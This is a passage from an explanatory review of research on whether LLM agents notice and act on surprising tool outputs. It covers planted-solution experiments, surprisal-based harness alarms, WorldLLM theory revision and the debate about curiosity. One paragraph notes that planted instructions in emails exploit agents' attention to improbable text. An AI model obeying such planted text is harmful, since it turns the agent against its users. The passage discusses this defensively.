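The best evidence on behaviour comes from Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*. They placed the complete solution to each task in the agent's environment and recorded whether the agent found it and, if so, whether it used it. They tested agents on Terminal-Bench, SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) and AppWorld (everyday tasks in simulated apps). In the first two, the solution was a file called `solution.sh` in the working directory. In AppWorld, it was a command whose documentation said it returned the complete solution.

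The table gives the range across three models, with ten attempts at each task. Both columns are shares of all runs.

| Benchmark | Agent came across the solution | Agent used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6.3% |

Because the last column counts all runs, it understates how often agents used a solution they had seen. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used about 46% of the solutions it saw, and the other two models used about 63%. The claim that agents ignore most of the solutions they find therefore holds there only for gpt-oss-120b. On the other two benchmarks, it holds for all three models by a wide margin.

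For two of the models, Engländer and colleagues had another language model read the agent's reasoning in the three turns after each discovery. It found no case where the agent avoided the solution because it suspected a trap. On SWE-Bench Verified, the reasoning didn't mention the solution in more than 96% of the runs where the agent saw it but didn't use it. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b mentioned it in about half of such runs and usually just moved on. Written reasoning may leave out some of what influences a model, but these results fit inattention better than distrust.

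The agents could also use the solutions. When instructed to find and run the file, gpt-oss-120b did so in 95% of runs, and its success rate rose from 56% to 82%. More reasoning also increased use of the solution on Terminal-Bench, from 11% at the lowest reasoning setting to 37% at the highest. With a file-editing tool, gpt-oss-120b used the planted solution on SWE-Bench less often (11% against 17%), although it solved more tasks (51% against 47%).

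Engländer and colleagues suggest that training causes the problem. Developers fine-tune agents on expert runs in which the tool outputs nearly always fit the expert's plan, so the model learns to look for particular information and gets little practice acting on anything else. The hypothesis is plausible, but they did not confirm it. They tried three kinds of additional training, including runs in which files disappeared and came back, and none made agents use the solutions more often.

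The experiment measured whether agents found the solution, used it and completed the task, but it didn't measure surprisal. The file name may or may not have been improbable in a directory listing. In AppWorld's list of apps, "solution" appears in alphabetical order between "simple_note" and "splitwise", which would make it less surprising than elsewhere. The results show that agents often fail to act on relevant and unexpected text, but not that the model gave that text a low probability.

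### Rare outcomes and changed environments

People tend to change course after a surprise, even when it gives them no reason to. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) compared 110 people with two language models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each participant chose between two options 100 times and saw the results of both options after every choice. In one task, option A always gave 0 points, while option B gave 1 point nine times out of ten and otherwise took away 10.

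People who had just chosen B sensibly switched to A more often after the rare loss (33%) than after an ordinary gain (22%). But people who had just chosen A, and so had avoided the loss, also switched more often after it. They moved to B 58% of the time after seeing it lose 10 points, compared with 48% after seeing it win.

Neither model did this, according to Horowitz and Plonsky, though they don't show that analysis. After the rare loss, the models mostly avoided B on the next choice, then went back to it one round later. They picked whichever option had just paid more 78% to 91% of the time, depending on the model and on how it received the history, compared with 67% for people.

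This is weak evidence about surprisal, because Horowitz and Plonsky didn't measure it. They suggest that the models lack the effect because they have no expectations about outcomes and simply respond to prompts. That seems wrong, since a language model assigns a probability to every possible payoff before it reads the result. A better reading is that the models' expectations didn't produce the human pattern of switching. Both models are also old, and the human pattern isn't a good target for an agent. The payoffs in these tasks never changed, so a rare loss was noise, and switching to B because it had just lost was a mistake.

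An agent can recognise that its environment has changed and still not revise its strategy. Singh and colleagues found that the average success rate of seven models fell from 84% to 53% on the easiest of their three sets of terminal tasks when the environment broke an assumption the agent relied on. A language model that labelled each run judged that GPT-5.5 recognised the change in 81% of runs and Grok-4.20 in 80%. But GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 78% of runs and Grok-4.20 in only 47%. An alarm that only signalled surprise would mostly repeat what Grok-4.20 had already recognised.

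Telling the agent exactly what had changed was more useful, recovering an average of 72% of the lost success rate. Training also helped. Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with ordinary reinforcement learning and with ECHO, which also trains the agent to predict terminal output. Success on the changed tasks was 11% with ordinary reinforcement learning and 26% with ECHO. ECHO also raised success on the unchanged tasks, so the gap between the two sets shrank only from 46 points to 42. Better prediction of observations seems to make an agent better overall, but not much better at coping with change in particular.

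### An alarm in the software around the agent

If the model doesn't act on surprisal by itself, the software that runs it, often called the harness, could. The harness already passes each tool return to the model, so it could also compute the return's surprisal and compare it with the normal range for that tool. If the surprisal fell outside that range, the harness could add a message asking the agent to read the record again or check it against another source, or it could run the check itself.

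In the nearest test of this idea, Engländer and colleagues had the harness add a message when the solution file first appeared, asking the agent to consider whether anything it had observed could be relevant to the task. Use of the solution rose from 37% to 53% of runs, and task success from 56% to 60%. But the harness knew where the solution was, so it could send the message at exactly the right moment. An alarm based on surprisal would miss some important tool returns and go off on many ordinary ones. Even a 1% false-alarm rate per return would interrupt about 39% of normal 50-step runs.

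The message could also be more specific than "look again". Surprisal is computed for each token, so the harness can point to the field that caused the alarm, such as the status or the refund amount. Singh and colleagues' result suggests that a specific description would help more than a general nudge, but they told the agent what had changed, whereas the harness would know only which text was improbable.

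Low surprisal when an agent re-reads a record doesn't confirm that the record is correct, because the model can predict the second copy from the first. A false "cancelled" that scored 6.2 nats the first time might score 0.01 the second time. The harness should therefore compare the two values directly, or score the second copy with the first removed from the prefix. Neither method catches a corrupt database that returns the same false value every time, so a different source is a better check.

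How sure the alarm has to be depends on what the agent is about to do. Let $\gamma$ be the probability that something has changed, $L$ the loss if the agent carries on regardless, $d$ the chance that a check would catch the problem, and $c$ the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile when

$$\gamma\, d\, L > c.$$

Suppose a check costs 2 cents and catches 80% of problems. It is worth making before a refund that could lose 40 euros whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.0006. In the lookup example, $\gamma$ was already 0.01 before any evidence, so the agent should check before every such refund without waiting for an alarm. If the possible loss is 1 euro, the threshold is 0.025, and a single failed lookup, which raised $\gamma$ to 0.34, is enough to justify a check. If the possible loss is 5 cents, the threshold is 0.5, and the agent should wait for a second failure. Surprisal is most useful in the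 middle of this range, where it is too expensive to check every time but careless never to check.

Judging by the shop tests, such an alarm would help most with false payment identifiers, which usually raised the conversation-based score without changing the agent's most probable next action. After failed calls, the agent often re-read anyway, and false statuses didn't reliably raise the scores.

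Another idea, so far only proposed, is to leave the agent's actions alone and lower its confidence whenever the return it predicted differs from the one it received. The agent could then ask for help once its confidence fell below some level. It would need to compare meanings instead of strings, or synonyms would lower its confidence for no reason.

An agent that follows up everything unexpected is also easier to attack. A planted instruction in an email and a planted solution in a directory are both improbable text that seems relevant. Google DeepMind's perplexity filter responded to such text by refusing to continue. Asking for an independent check is a compromise between refusing and obeying, as long as the source for the check doesn't come from the suspicious text.

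### Theories that make observations more probable

An agent can also use surprisal to revise its picture of the environment. *WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that keeps written theories about how a small text-based game works and evaluates them by how probable they make the observed events. The player moves around a room, picks up objects and combines them. Water makes a seed grow into a plant, a grown plant feeds a small animal, and two grown plants feed a large one.

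Levy and colleagues' system has three parts, called the Scientist, the Statistician and the Experimenter. The Scientist writes theories, and the Statistician uses them, along with the current state and an action, to assign a probability to the state that followed. Both are language models (Phi-3-mini, a small model, in these experiments). The Experimenter is a separate policy that plays the game. In one version, its reward for each step is the surprisal of the result under the current theories, so it learns to seek outcomes that the theories predict badly.

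The system starts with no theories. In each round, the Experimenter plays and the system keeps 150 transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the resulting state. The Statistician scores the current theories $T$ by adding up the log-probabilities of the results:

$$\mathcal{L}(T) = \sum_{(s,a,s')} \ln P(s' \mid s, a, T).$$

The Scientist then reads the transitions and the current theories and writes a revised set, $T'$, which the Statistician scores on the same transitions. The system always accepts the revision if the score goes up. If the score goes down, it accepts the revision with probability $e^{\mathcal{L}(T')-\mathcal{L}(T)}$, which is 37% for a drop of 1 nat and less than 1% for a drop of 5 nats. Accepting some worse revisions helps the system escape from theories that no small edit would improve. After five proposals, the Experimenter trains on its new rewards and the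 next round begins. Each experiment ran for 400 rounds.

The difference between the two scores is a log-likelihood ratio, with the new theory in place of "change" and the old one in place of "no change". The hard part of the Bayes factor was specifying in advance what a changed environment would look like. Here a language model writes the new theory after seeing the evidence.

In the shop, suppose the agent's notes don't cover unpaid orders and it gives each "cancelled" a probability of 0.002. Adding a note that the shop cancels unpaid orders after a day might raise that probability to 0.9. Three such cancellations would then favour the new note by about 18 nats. But a note that listed the three order numbers as cancelled would score just as well, so a note written to fit past records has to be tested on later ones.

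Levy and colleagues took the theories from the version that rewarded surprisal and tested them on a fixed set of transitions. The table shows how often the correct result was among the model's three most probable valid results. The last three columns use a version of the game with different wording.

| Transition | No theories | With theories | New wording, no theories | New wording, with theories | New wording, fine-tuned model |
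|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving to an object | 82% | 100% | 28% | 43% | 88% |
| Picking up one object | 100% | 67% | 85% | 30% | 24% |
| Holding two objects | 0% | 34% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Growing a plant | 0% | 74% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Growing a small animal | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 21% |
| Growing a large animal | 0% | 29% | 0% | 0% | 67% |

The theories clearly helped with plants, but accuracy on picking up an object fell. The test set contained only six examples of growing a small animal and three of growing a large one. Fine-tuning the model on the same transitions did much better in the original game, reaching 100% accuracy on every type.

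For small animals, the theories raised the log-probability of the correct result considerably but hardly ever put it among the top three. One example of growing a plant suggests why. The theories made all the possible results in that example more probable, including the wrong ones, so some of the drop in surprisal came from learning the wording of the game's messages rather than its rules.

The new wording exposed the same weakness, because the theories often quoted examples from the original game that no longer matched. Levy and colleagues tested the existing theories without letting the system revise them, so the result doesn't show how quickly it would recover from a change. An agent that revised its notes after a tool update might do better.

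The rules of the game never changed during the experiment, and the researchers warn that rewarding surprisal may work less well elsewhere. In this game, complicated events happen to have longer descriptions, which makes them harder to predict, so the reward leads the Experimenter to seek them out. In a random environment, the same reward would lead it to seek out noise, as with the television in the maze. Rewarding the change in prediction between rounds should avoid that problem, but it did badly here. The player spent most of its time walking from object to object, and the theories explained little besides this movement.

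WorldLLM also needs a lot of interaction and compute. Its policy took 3,600 game steps in each round, or 1.44 million in total, and the Statistician scored about 300,000 transitions under proposed theories. An agent that calls a tool three times can't do this, but it could still use the central step: write two or three explanations of a surprising record and score them on the records it already has.

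### Fixed weights and learning in context

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that today's agents don't explore out of curiosity. They reason that a deployed model's weights don't change, so it computes the same function from a context to a distribution over next tokens before and after the agent reads a tool return. Raising the temperature or searching over many drafts changes how the software samples from that function, and retrieving documents changes its input, but none of these changes the function itself.

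One definition of curiosity, drawn from reinforcement learning, requires an agent to predict how its environment will respond, improve those predictions from what it observes, choose actions because it expects to learn from them, and keep what it has learned after the original text has left its context. An agent with no assigned problem must also decide what to investigate.

One objection is that a fixed function can still learn. A simple formula for estimating a failure rate after $k$ failures in $n$ calls is $(k+1)/(n+2)$. After eight calls without a failure it gives 10%, and after four more calls that all fail it gives 36%. Only the input to the formula has changed. A language model's context plays the same role as that input, and Amayuelas and colleagues acknowledge earlier work that interprets learning from context as a form of Bayesian inference. Li, Wang and colleagues also found that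 three examples in the context improved Claude Sonnet 4.5's predictions in most of their environments, which supports the objection.

Amayuelas and colleagues largely accept this. They grant that learning in context can satisfy their requirements for predicting and for improving predictions. They argue that an ordinary agent fails the other two because it chooses actions to finish its task, not to improve its predictions, and loses what it learned when the text drops out of its context. They also credit WorldLLM with meeting all four requirements without changing the model's weights. Their argument is therefore against the model on its own, and a system built around a model with fixed weights could still meet the requirements.

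One piece of their evidence is weaker than they suggest. They cite Engländer and colleagues as reporting that agents with tools don't measurably improve a prediction from their observations, but that experiment recorded whether agents used a planted solution and didn't measure predictions. An agent could get better at predicting its environment and still ignore the planted solution.

For detecting change, the disagreement comes down to whether the evidence turns up in the agent's normal work. When a shop starts to cancel unpaid orders, the agent sees the cancellations as it works. A model that learns from its context, together with a harness that reacts to surprisal, might then be enough, even though such an agent never seeks out surprises. A broken search index is harder to detect, because the agent has to run a test search for a product that it knows is in stock. The search doesn't help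 the customer, so an agent that chooses actions only to finish its task has no reason to run it.

Remembering what it learned may be the easier problem for an agent. It can write "unpaid orders are cancelled after a day" in a file that it reads at the start of every session, and the next cancellation will have low surprisal without any change to the agent's weights. A mistaken note would last just as long. If the original cancellations came from a corrupt database, the note would make later false records look normal and accurate ones look surprising.
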